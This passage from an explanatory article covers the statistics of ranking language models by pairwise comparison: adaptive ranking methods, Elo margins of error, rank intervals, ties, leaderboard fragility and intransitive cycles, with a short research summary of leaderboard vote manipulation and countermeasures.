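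Comparisons aren't independent when they use clusters of similar prompts, like those that made a thousand comparisons worth only two hundred. The same is true of repeats that always give the same result, as when a deterministic judge rereads the same two answers. Gu and Xu cite earlier work on ranking with only one comparison per pair, where no method can reliably sort a long list exactly. Comparing a pair again avoids this limit only if the prompt is new.

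Choosing the winner of a tie at random, as Ren and colleagues do, is convenient in a proof but increases the number of comparisons needed in practice. In the earlier example with failure rates of 2% and 4%, settling ties with coin flips would cut the safer model's win rate to 51% and raise the number of prompts needed from about 1,100 to about 19,600.

Judges can also differ systematically in what they prefer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) derives a guarantee of a similar form for ranking items by their average value across such judges. The sample size is on the order of (m/ε²) × log(m/δ), where m is the number of items and ε is the precision. Items can therefore be ranked even when judges disagree, but the ranking describes an average over a particular group of judges.

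### Choosing the next comparison

Most of these methods are adaptive: they use the results so far to choose the next comparison. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, propose a particularly simple one. It ranks models by Borda score, the average win rate against all the others, and can stop at whatever level of detail the user wants. For finding the top k of n models, it works as follows:

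1. In each round, every unsettled model faces one opponent, drawn at random from all the other models.
2. The method updates each unsettled model's share of wins, which estimates its Borda score.
3. It calculates a margin of error that shrinks as the number of rounds t grows: α = √(log(125n × log(1.12t)/δ) / t).
4. A model joins the top group once its share is more than 4α above that of the best model outside the current top k. It joins the rest once its share is more than 4α below that of the last model inside.
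5. Settled models no longer take turns of their own, though others can still draw them as opponents. The method ends when every model is settled.

Choosing opponents at random gives every rival equal weight on average, which avoids the distortion an uneven match schedule can cause. Settled models need to stay in the draw for the same reason, because win shares against only the unsettled models would no longer estimate the original Borda scores.

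The margin in step 3 is very cautious. Heckel and colleagues use a much narrower one in their simulations, with α about a quarter as large and smaller constants inside the logarithm. The next table applies the narrower margin to the ten models from the start of this section, with δ = 0.05. If win rates are additive, as I assume here, the top model beats the bottom one 86% of the time and neighbouring Borda scores are about 0.05 apart. The figures are estimates of when these gaps would exceed the margins.

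| Goal | Approximate comparisons |
|---|---|
| The best model | 10,000 |
| The top three, in any order | 10,000 |
| Tiers of three, four and three | 18,000 |
| The full order | 37,000 |

With the original margin, putting all the models in order would take nearly 900,000 comparisons. Both margins have the same 5% error target, so a theoretical guarantee can tell us little about how many comparisons a ranking takes in practice.

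Adaptive choice helps most when the goal lets many models drop out early. In a search for the best model, the bottom five drop out after fewer than 150 turns each, whereas the top two need about 4,100 each. If no model dropped out, all ten would have to continue until the top two separated, and the total would rise from 10,000 turns to 41,000. Dropping out hardly helps in finding the full order, because these models are evenly spaced and each has a close neighbour.

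Adaptive choice also complicates the statistics, because the number of comparisons a model receives depends on its earlier results. Formulas that assume a fixed design can then give misleading margins of error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops confidence statements for a whole ranking that remain valid under adaptive sampling. It also combines human verdicts with predictions from a model judge. In partly simulated experiments, the combination gave narrower intervals and confirmed rankings better than human verdicts alone.

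An evaluator can choose the task as well as the models to compare, a problem that *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) studies. For safety tests, this could mean running fewer comparisons on prompts that every model refuses. That would change the mix of prompts, so the evaluator would have to reweight the results to describe the original mix.

### Cheaper goals than an exact order

Few decisions depend on whether a model is seventh or eighth. Someone choosing a model to deploy needs the best one, or a shortlist for closer testing, and a purchasing rule might only have to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

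Feige and colleagues show that finding the best of n models takes on the order of n × log(1/δ) comparisons when each comparison has a fixed accuracy. Unlike the number needed for sorting, this has no n inside the logarithm. They describe a knockout tournament in which pairs play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Later rounds have fewer competitors, so the whole tournament takes only about 3n games even though matches get longer. Multiplying the length of every match by a factor proportional to log(1/δ) makes the result as reliable as required. Finding the k-th best model takes on the order of n × log(m/δ) comparisons, where m is the smaller of k and n − k.

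For a shortlist, the only mistakes that matter are those that misorder a model that belongs on it and one that doesn't. With ten models and three places, there are 21 such pairs. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) treats the choice of comparisons as a game against an opponent who always picks the pair that the data separate least well. Its method estimates the best allocation of comparisons as the results come in. If a Bradley-Terry or similar model holds, the expected number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum, including the constant factor, as the allowed probability of error, δ, goes to zero.

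The advantage is less clear at ordinary error rates. Goldberger and Rudi simulated their method alongside Heckel's and an older elimination method, with δ = 0.01. Their method needed fewer comparisons than the other two when strengths were random within a fixed range. When strengths were evenly spaced, the number of comparisons it needed rose as they added models, while the number for the elimination method did not. They attribute this to a stopping rule that is too strict unless δ is very small. Every method found the correct shortlist in all the simulations, so the other methods may also be stricter than necessary.

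Sorting models into broad tiers takes few comparisons if the boundaries fall in wide gaps between models. If a boundary falls between two nearly tied models, the method has to separate them, which can take nearly as many comparisons as ranking the whole set. An evaluator who is free to move the boundary to the nearest wide gap avoids this, but the number of models in each tier then depends on the data.

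Another option is to accept small errors. A ranking is correct up to a tolerance ε if no model beats a higher-ranked one with a probability above one half plus ε. With ε = 0.02, for example, two models that split their comparisons 51 to 49 may appear in either order. The number of comparisons needed is then of the order of (n/ε²) × log(n/δ), however close the models are. This result requires strong stochastic transitivity and that the gap between two models not exceed the sum of the gaps between successive models ranked from one to the other. Ren and colleagues suggest running an exact method and a tolerant one side by side and accepting whichever finishes first. An exact method can't be relied on to finish if two models are equally good, so some tolerance is necessary in practice.

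Another way to measure a ranking's error is to count the pairs it puts in the wrong order. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve under the Bradley-Terry model, assuming roughly evenly spaced strengths. For models that are not extremely close together, this error depends on the product Lpβ, where L is the number of comparisons for each pair tested, p is the proportion of pairs tested, and β is the smallest difference in strength between neighbours. When the product is below about one, the error falls in inverse proportion to its square root, so halving the number of misplaced pairs takes four times the data. Above that, the error falls exponentially as the product grows.

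The ten-model example is in the second range. With 20 comparisons for each of the 45 pairs, or 900 in total, a Bradley-Terry fit puts about two pairs in the wrong order on average. With 100 per pair, or 4,500, the whole order is right about 85% of the time. An approximately correct ranking therefore takes far fewer comparisons than the 20,000 needed for a proven one, but you can't tell from the 900 comparisons which pairs are in the wrong order.

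A judge could also compare more than two answers at once. If verdicts are nearly free of noise, picking the best of m answers reduces the number of judgments by a factor of about log m. But Ren and colleagues prove that under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model to larger groups, this saves no more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) covers the case where judges rank all the items each time. A ranking of ten answers contains 45 pairwise results, though they are not independent. The paper gives a method that finds an order correct to within a tolerance, using a number of rankings within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

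### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Heckel and colleagues' method assumes nothing about how win rates fit together. One might expect a method that relies on the Bradley-Terry model to need far fewer comparisons, since it has only one number per model to estimate. Their main theoretical result is that it doesn't, provided win rates stay away from 0 and 1. Even a method that knows the Bradley-Terry model holds must make a number of comparisons of the order of

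log(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/(Borda gap)²

Each term depends on the distance between a model's Borda score and the nearest score on the other side of the boundary relevant to the goal. The number of comparisons the paper's own method needs contains the same sum, multiplied by log(n/δ) and a very slowly growing term. The assumption therefore reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, apart from constants.

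The assumption can also do harm when it is false. In one simulation, Heckel and colleagues started with ten items that fitted the Bradley-Terry model and replaced a growing fraction of the win rates with random numbers. Their method still found the item with the highest Borda score. Two methods that rely on stronger assumptions needed many more comparisons and often chose the wrong item, even when the data departed only slightly from the model. Neither was designed for such data, but nobody can know beforehand whether safety results will fit the model.

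The result no longer holds when outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose each model always beats every model below it. The best and second-best models then both beat all the others, so only their direct comparison separates them. With ten models, a method that draws opponents at random will match one of these two with the other only one time in nine. A sorting method makes that comparison much sooner because it uses each result to choose a more informative opponent. Here, Heckel and colleagues' method takes on the order of n² × log n comparisons to find the best of n models, while sorting takes on the order of n × log n. In their simulations with ten items, methods built on stronger assumptions did better than theirs only when the largest win rate was close to one.

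Safety comparisons can come close to this extreme if the evaluator discards ties. Without ties, Claude 2's win rate against GPT-3.5 on the basic *SALAD-Bench* questions is at least 98%. Counting ties as half-wins moves the win rate towards one half, so how the evaluator counts ties also affects which ranking method is efficient.

Lopsided comparisons give little information under the Bradley-Terry model. The information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one model's win rate against the other. This is 0.25 for equal models, 0.12 for a win rate of 86%, and 0.01 for 99%. Chen and colleagues therefore use a small set of preliminary comparisons to sort the models into leagues of similar strength, then estimate strengths using only comparisons between close opponents from the same or nearby leagues. A leaderboard that compares a strong new model with every old one uses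 many of its comparisons on results that are easy to predict.

Even when strong stochastic transitivity holds, finding the order from Borda scores can take many comparisons. Suppose each of ten models beats every lower one exactly 55% of the time, however far apart they are in the order. Neighbouring Borda scores then differ by only 0.011, because two neighbours have identical win rates against the other eight models. At that margin, Heckel and colleagues' method would need about 700,000 comparisons for the full order, compared with 37,000 when win rates were additive. Insertion methods depend instead on the head-to-head gaps, which are still at least 0.05. The saving here comes from comparing neighbours directly, which doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model.

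### When no exact order exists

If A, B and C form the cycle described earlier, they have no exact order, but an insertion method may still return an order. Suppose it has placed A above B and now compares C with B. B wins most of these comparisons, so the method puts C at the bottom and finishes without ever comparing C with A. If it had started with A and C, it would have put C first, and B might have ended up last. The method is guaranteed to be right with probability 1 − δ only when weak stochastic transitivity holds, and its output doesn't show whether it does.

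Borda scores put models in order whatever the pattern of wins, except when scores tie exactly. Heckel and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds without transitivity, but only for ranking models by how well they do against an average opponent from this particular pool. If each of the three models in the cycle beats the next 60% of the time, all three have a true Borda score of 50%, and the method will probably keep running instead of producing a false order.

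Adding or removing other models can reverse the ranking of A and B. In the earlier table, B led A by 62.5% to 57.5% on Borda score. If the evaluator removes C, A leads B by 55% to 45%, their head-to-head result. If C stays and the evaluator adds a fourth model, D, that loses to A 95% of the time and to B 60% of the time, A's score becomes 70% and B's about 62%, so A also leads. A and B respond to prompts in the same way in all three pools, and the evaluator can't determine which pool is right by collecting more comparisons.

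## How uncertain a fitted Elo score is

Public leaderboards usually fit Bradley-Terry scores to all their models at once, using whatever votes arrive rather than collecting votes to rank a particular pair. They publish the scores, sometimes with margins of error, and those margins are often wider than the gaps between neighbouring models.

### From the fit to a margin of error

The fit is a maximum-likelihood estimate. The sum it maximises, the log-likelihood, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gives to the actual results:

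ℓ = Σ ln P(winner beats loser)

If ℓ drops quickly as a strength moves away from its best value, the data determine that strength precisely. If ℓ is nearly flat, many values fit almost equally well. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the curvature at the peak, which is the information described in the previous section. With two models and n decisive comparisons, the standard error of the fitted difference is

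174 / √(n × p(1 − p)) Elo points

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B. Its estimated lead is 70 Elo points with a standard error of 36, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 140 points. A's true win rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

With more models, the software collects the information about all pairs in a matrix and inverts it to get the variances. The bootstrap needs no formula. It draws N comparisons at random from the actual N, allowing repeats, and refits the scores, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of each model's refitted scores is its interval. LMArena replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in its released code, partly for speed.

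In their usual forms, both methods treat comparisons as independent. If some voters cast many votes or many prompts share a template, the bootstrap should resample all the comparisons from a voter or template together. Neither method corrects scores from sequential Elo updates. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that these scores never settle on the true strengths.

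### Five hundred votes for ten models

A simple case shows how the margin depends on the number of models. Suppose M models are nearly equal and each pair meets n times, always with a decisive result. The direct comparisons between A and B supply n/4 units of information about their difference. A third model, C, supplies some too, because A's results against C and C's against B can be chained. Each link has a variance of 4/n, so the chain has a variance of 8/n and supplies n/8 units. There are M − 2 such chains, and by symmetry longer ones add nothing. The total is

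n/4 + (M − 2) × n/8 = nM/8

The variance of the difference is the inverse, 8/(nM). All the pairs together make N = nM(M − 1)/2 comparisons, and substituting for n gives

standard error of a difference = 174 × √(4(M − 1)/N) Elo points

This is the best case for a balanced schedule, because lopsided comparisons supply less information.

The Safety Arena, a public voting site, had 500 comparisons across 12 safety categories when its creators introduced it. They didn't say how many models it covered. The table assumes ten nearly equal models, a balanced schedule and no ties.

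| | Comparisons | 95% margin for a difference | Average distance from first to last if all ten models were equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 500 | ±91 points | about 100 points |
| One category | 42 | ±316 points | about 350 points |

A lead of 91 points corresponds to a 63% win rate, and one of 316 points to 86%. Within a category, even a 316-point lead could be chance. Each category would have fewer comparisons than the 45 pairs of models, and the normal approximation behind the margin is doubtful with so few. If a model won all of its eight or so comparisons, the fit would give it an infinite score. Clustering widens the margins further, and a design effect of 5 would increase the overall margin from ±91 to ±204 points.

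The Safety Arena's creators acknowledged that the samples for each pair were still growing. With ten models, each would have had 100 comparisons. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If those votes are all decisive and the opponents are evenly matched with well-known scores, the margin of error is about ±22 points.

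By this formula, detecting a 35-point difference between two models with 80% power takes 783 direct comparisons, but about 7,000 on a leaderboard that spreads comparisons evenly over ten models. Only 156 of those 7,000 are between the two models in question, and chains of comparisons through the other eight models supply four fifths of the information about their difference. The leaderboard is efficient for someone who wants all 45 pairwise differences, but the chains are valid only if win rates are additive.

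Data from other categories could also help estimate scores in small ones. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) assumes that a few underlying factors explain how models' scores vary across tasks, and estimates all the tasks together. In simulations and on Arena data, this made better use of sparse comparisons than ranking each category separately. For a shortlist, the method sorts models into three groups: certainly on it, certainly off it, and statistically unresolved.

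### A score interval is not a rank interval

Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the margin on a single score depends on what is fixed by convention. In The Safety Arena example, if the average of the ten scores is fixed, each score has a margin of ±61 points. If one model's score is fixed instead, that score has no margin and the other nine each have a margin of ±91. The margin for the difference between any two models is ±91 in both cases.

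Checking whether two intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a single pair. With the average fixed, a difference of 91 points is significant, but the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 123 points apart.

The uncertainty in a model's rank depends not only on its score's margin of error but also on how many other models have similar scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, analysed 45 models from a public set of Arena votes. Qwen3-235B without its thinking mode and Mistral Medium both had margins of about ±6 points, but Qwen3-235B could rank anywhere from 9th to 11th and Mistral Medium anywhere from 10th to 20th.

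Arena now publishes a raw rank, which is simply the position of a model's score, and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank the model could have:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier rule gave each model only the first of these numbers, so every model appeared at its best rank. Under that rule, six models in Neuhof and Benjamini's data would have shared second place.

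Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. For example, OpenAI's o3 had a rank spread of 2 to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 4 to 8, so they counted as tied even though o3's score interval lay entirely above Gemini's.

The spread doesn't explicitly correct for the number of models either. Neuhof and Benjamini build rank intervals by testing each model against every other one and counting the significant results, with a stricter threshold because there are many tests. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same approach for benchmark results. On the Arena data, the corrected interval was the same as the rank spread for 23 of the 45 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. The two agree this closely because requiring intervals not to overlap amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level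 instead of 5%, which makes up for much of the missing correction.

Bootstrapping the ranks directly is riskier. In simulations where some models were truly tied, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the counting method. The bootstrap resamples data in which chance has already put the tied models in some order, so its intervals tend to miss some of the ranks those models share.

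The guarantee can cover one model's rank or all the ranks at once, a distinction that *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes explicit. Covering all the ranks requires margins wide enough to hold for every pair at once. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes in its proof that if every pairwise interval contains the true difference, every order the intervals imply is correct. In The Safety Arena example, a difference must exceed 91 points to settle the order of one pair chosen in advance, about 129 to count towards one model's rank, and about 147 to count towards a complete ranking.

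### Ties change the margin as well as the score

Earlier, two models that failed on 2% and 4% of prompts tied on 94% of them. Suppose they answer 1,100 prompts. The same results then support three different statements about the safer model's lead:

| Treatment of ties | Lead and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Discarded | 124 ± 90 points |
| Half a win each, standard formula | 7 ± 21 points |
| Half a win each, bootstrap | 7 ± 5 points |

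The difference is significant in the first and last rows. The middle row is wrong because the standard formula assumes each tie varies as much as a coin flip, when it varies much less. A leaderboard that counts ties as half-wins therefore needs a bootstrap or a formula that uses the observed variation. Chatbot Arena's fit entered each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, according to Huang and colleagues. This gives the same scores as half-wins but doubles the apparent number of comparisons, so the margin of error has to be corrected for the doubling.

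Other models give ties a probability of their own. Write a and b for e raised to the two strengths. Davidson's model from 1970 sets

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν controls how common ties are. The odds of a win against a loss are still a to b, so the scores keep their usual meaning. The older Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. In both, ties are most likely between models of similar strength.

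Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that a single tie parameter, ν, was not enough for Chatbot Arena. Both statistical models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the tie parameter depend on which two AI models were being compared cut those errors about a hundredfold. Safety comparisons probably need this flexibility even more, because a high rate of ties can mean either that both models are cautious and refuse or that both are reckless and comply.

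The mix of votes can change too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It ignores these comparisons when the user skips the vote, so all the votes it counts from them are decisive. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, and it added a term for each bias to the fit.

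### When two votes decide first place

A margin of error describes what would happen if the votes were drawn again. Huang and colleagues asked instead how few of the existing votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every combination is impractical, so their method takes a shortcut:

1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and finds the closest pair of models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place.
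2. It estimates how much deleting each vote would change the difference between them.
3. It deletes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. It refits the model to check whether the order has really changed, and moves on to the next pair if it hasn't.

Because of step 4, every reversal the method reports is real, though it can miss some. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the idea to adding and reversing votes. The table gives the number of votes that changed the top model. MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully designed questions, and the others are crowdsourced.

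| Data set | Judge | Votes | Deleted, Huang and colleagues | Deleted, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

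In the historical Chatbot Arena data, deleting just two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Such upsets matter because a vote's pull on a score is proportional to how far the result is from the expected one. A model 400 points ahead should win 91% of the time, so a win pulls its score up by 0.09 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.91. Deleting one such loss therefore helps the favourite as much as adding ten wins against the same opponent, and nearly twice as much as deleting a loss to an equal, which pulls its score down by 0.5.

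Even so, one upset barely changes a score based on thousands of votes. For a model with 5,000 comparisons against roughly equal opponents, deleting two losses of this kind raises the score by about a quarter of a point. The 95% margin for the difference between two such models is about ±14 points. Two votes could decide first place only because the leaders were practically tied, which an ordinary confidence interval would also have shown.

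The percentages also depend on the size of the data set. When two models meet N times, the smallest statistically significant lead is about 1.96√N votes. That is 0.8% of the votes when N is 57,477 but 3.4% when N is 3,355, so a larger data set looks more fragile in percentage terms even when the evidence is equally strong. MT-bench is still far sturdier, since it takes 92 deletions to change its top model. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert judges and designed questions. It also has only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would have the same effect.

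Random deletions had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and it never changed in any other data set. They also repeated the targeted test on rankings built from bootstrap intervals, where several models can share first place. Changing the top group in Chatbot Arena then took 29 deletions instead of two. That is still few, because a model whose interval only just misses the leader's can join the group after a tiny shift.

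Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder target, which required two neighbouring models to swap places and end up with intervals that didn't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though the intervals were approximate. They also removed whole models, as happens when a leaderboard retires one. In the Chatbot Arena data, removing the most influential model took away 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. They propose using such tests to audit leaderboards, and collecting more comparisons or delaying an update when a result is fragile.

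### Deliberate manipulation

Someone with a stake in the ranking can choose which votes to add. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models, adding as many as 10,000 votes or ten copies of a model.

| Attack | Method | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Casting whichever vote most helps the target model, even when it isn't in the comparison | 20 places |
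| Nomination | Submitting copies of a model that the target beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Prompting | Writing prompts in a language where the target does well, then voting honestly | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting | Both of the above | 45 places |

Votes on other models help the target because its score depends on how strong its opponents and rivals appear. Voting for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the worse answer, raised models by up to 15 places. This requires recognising anonymous models. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with over 80% precision from the probability each one assigned to the answer, but did less well with models available only through an API.

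Manipulating rankings through the choice of prompts is harder to police because each vote can be sincere. Prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 prompts could change some models' ranks. Nominating extra copies of a model works because results depart from the Bradley-Terry model. If win rates were additive, the copies would not shift the expected scores.

The number of votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its total votes. Moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. On a leaderboard with five million votes, 2% is 100,000. If the same proportion held on a site with 500 votes, it would be ten.

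Fleisig and colleagues recommend countering strategic voting with verified accounts, checks for voters whose choices always benefit one model, and limits on viewing comparisons without voting. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. A leaderboard can counter strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many similar Hungarian prompts count no more than a few.

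For nomination, Fleisig and colleagues tested a fit that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It cut the largest rise an attack could produce from 15 places to eight, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

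## What Elo reports when win rates form cycles or do not add up

A leaderboard's margins of error show how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but even those scores may fit the true win rates badly. The fit is poor when the win rates form a cycle, or when they have a consistent order but are not additive. The scores then depend partly on which pairs of models were compared and how often.

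### How ordinary safety prompts can produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require erratic models. Suppose a safety test covers three topics, and within each topic the judge always puts three models in the same order:

| Topic | Share of prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 40% | A | B | C |
| Fraud | 30% | B | C | A |
| Self-harm | 30% | C | A | B |

A beats B on weapons and self-harm, which together make up 70% of the prompts. B beats C on weapons and fraud, also 70%. C beats A on fraud and self-harm, which make up 60%. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle Condorcet's paradox.

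These win rates are also far from additive. If they were, the first two would put A's win rate against C at 84%, but it is only 40%.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version won practically every game against another program, Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo scores fitted to eight programs ranked the usual loser higher in two of these three pairings.

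### Where the scores settle

Under Elo's updates, a model's score rises on average if it wins more often than its score implies, and falls if it wins less often. Hamilton and colleagues call a set of scores final if the expected change is zero for every model. This gives their stability equation:

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ × (Pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ) = 0 for every model i

Qᵢⱼ is the share of all comparisons between models i and j, Pᵢⱼ is i's true win rate against j, and Eᵢⱼ is the win rate the scores imply.

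They prove that exactly one set of scores solves the equation, apart from adding the same constant to every score, provided the match schedule is fixed and connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two models. A solution exists because the average update pulls very extreme scores back towards the middle. If there were a second solution, some model's score would rise at least as much as any other's between the first and the second. Its implied win rates would then be no lower than before, so its equation could balance only if all its opponents' scores rose by the same amount. The same argument applies to each opponent in turn, so every score must rise by that amount.

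These final scores are also the Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data, so replacing Elo's updates with a fit doesn't avoid the problems below.

If all three pairs in the example meet equally often, the final scores are +23 for A, 0 for B and −23 for C, relative to their average. Under these scores, A should beat B 53% of the time and C 57% of the time. A's actual win rate is 17 percentage points higher against B and 17 points lower against C. With K = 32, A's score stops moving because A gains about five points per game against B and loses about five per game against C.

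### The schedule can decide which model comes first

The next table gives the final scores under six schedules. The true win rates are the same in every row.

| Schedule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C | +147 | 0 | −147 |
| Only B–C and C–A | −96 | +122 | −26 |
| Only C–A and A–B | +26 | −122 | +96 |
| All three pairs equally often | +23 | 0 | −23 |
| C–A twice as often as each other pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
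| C–A ten times as often as each other pair | −27 | 0 | +27 |

In the first row, A leads C by 294 points, which implies that A would win 84% of their comparisons. In the second, B leads A by 218 points, which implies that B would win 78% of the time, but its true win rate against A is 30%. The third row has an error of the same size for C against B. Each model ranks first in at least one of the three rows.

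The schedule can change the ranking even when every pair meets. If C and A meet twice as often as the other pairs, all three models tie. If they meet more often than that, C comes first.

Hamilton and colleagues use schedules like the first three to prove that this dependence is unavoidable whenever win rates are not additive. The sparsest connected schedule is a spanning tree, which links all the models without forming any loops. On a tree, the scores can match the log-odds of every scheduled pair exactly, so the difference between any two models' scores is the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them.

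If win rates are not additive, some pair of models is connected by two paths whose point differences add up to different totals. In the example, the direct path from A to C gives −70 points and the path through B gives +294. A tree containing the first path therefore produces different final scores from a tree containing the second. Changing the schedule gradually from one tree to the other changes the scores gradually too, so infinitely many sets of final scores are possible.

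A benchmark that gives every model the same prompts has an even schedule, but public leaderboards usually don't. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a Chatbot Arena battle, so models tended to meet opponents of similar strength. An even schedule puts A first because A has the highest Borda score, 55%, but that score depends on which other models are in the pool.

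### More comparisons make the wrong number more precise

With an even schedule, the usual formula gives these margins for A's lead over C:

| Comparisons per pair | A's lead over C, 95% margin | Implied win rate of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 ± 56 points | 49% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 47 ± 18 points | 54% to 59% |
| 10,000 | 47 ± 6 points | 56% to 58% |

A's true win rate against C is 40%. At 100 comparisons per pair, the interval around A's Elo lead over C still includes an even match. At 1,000, the lead is clearly significant, even though C has won about 600 of its 1,000 comparisons with A. A reader who sees only the scores and margins would conclude that A is safer than C, and would become more confident as votes accumulate.

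Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), measures how well the scores predict results. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693, and using the true win rates would give 0.632. The final Elo scores give 0.689, so they are hardly better than guessing 50%, however much data goes into them.

### Splitting the log-odds into an additive and a cyclic part

The Hodge decomposition separates what scores can represent from what they can't. It applies to the log-odds of all the pairs, and for a full set of models it works as follows:

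1. Average each model's log-odds against every model in the pool, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. This is the model's additive score.
2. For each pair, subtract one additive score from the other. The differences are the additive part.
3. Subtract the additive part from the true log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

In the example, on the Elo scale:

| Pairing | True log-odds | Additive part | Cyclic part |
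|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 147.2 | 25.6 | 121.6 |
| B over C | 147.2 | 25.6 | 121.6 |
| C over A | 70.4 | −51.2 | 121.6 |

The additive scores are +25.6, 0 and −25.6, close to the fitted scores of +23, 0 and −23. They differ slightly because the decomposition averages log-odds, whereas a fit to evenly scheduled comparisons matches average win rates. With the cyclic part alone, each model would beat the next 67% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate if the prompts were split equally among the three topics.

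In this example, the log-odds around the loop of three models sum to 364.8 points, and the cyclic part is one third of that sum. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo scores can reproduce all the win rates exactly only if this sum is zero for every set of three models. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. The cyclic part accounts for 92% of that total here.

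Hamilton and colleagues turn the split into a single measure of intransitivity:

I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the additive part)

The size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared log-odds, counting each pair in both directions. Results with a value above 1 are called effectively intransitive, and those with a value below 1 are called predominantly transitive. The example has a value of 1.8.

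Win rates can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. According to *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), cycles occur when the cyclic part dominates the additive part. In the first section's table of three hypothetical models, A beat B 55% of the time, A beat C 60% and B beat C 80%. The cyclic part is 68 points per pair, but the order A, B, C fits all three results and the measure is only 0.7. The additive part puts B 34 points above A, and the cyclic part turns this into a narrow win for A.

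The decomposition needs a direct estimate of the win rate for every pair. Win rates calculated from fitted Elo scores can't fill in missing pairs, because their cyclic part is always zero. Noise in the estimates almost always produces some cyclic part, even when the true win rates are additive, so a nonzero value needs a statistical test to check whether it is more than noise.

### Elo can get the order wrong without a cycle

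Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study a family of games with three players. The first beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the correct order is first, second, third. But Elo gives the second player the highest score if γ is close to one half and δ is close to one.

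The exact boundary follows from the rule that an evenly scheduled fit ranks models by their total wins. The first player's expected total is 2γ, and the second's is (1 − γ) + δ. Elo therefore puts the second player first whenever

δ > 3γ − 1

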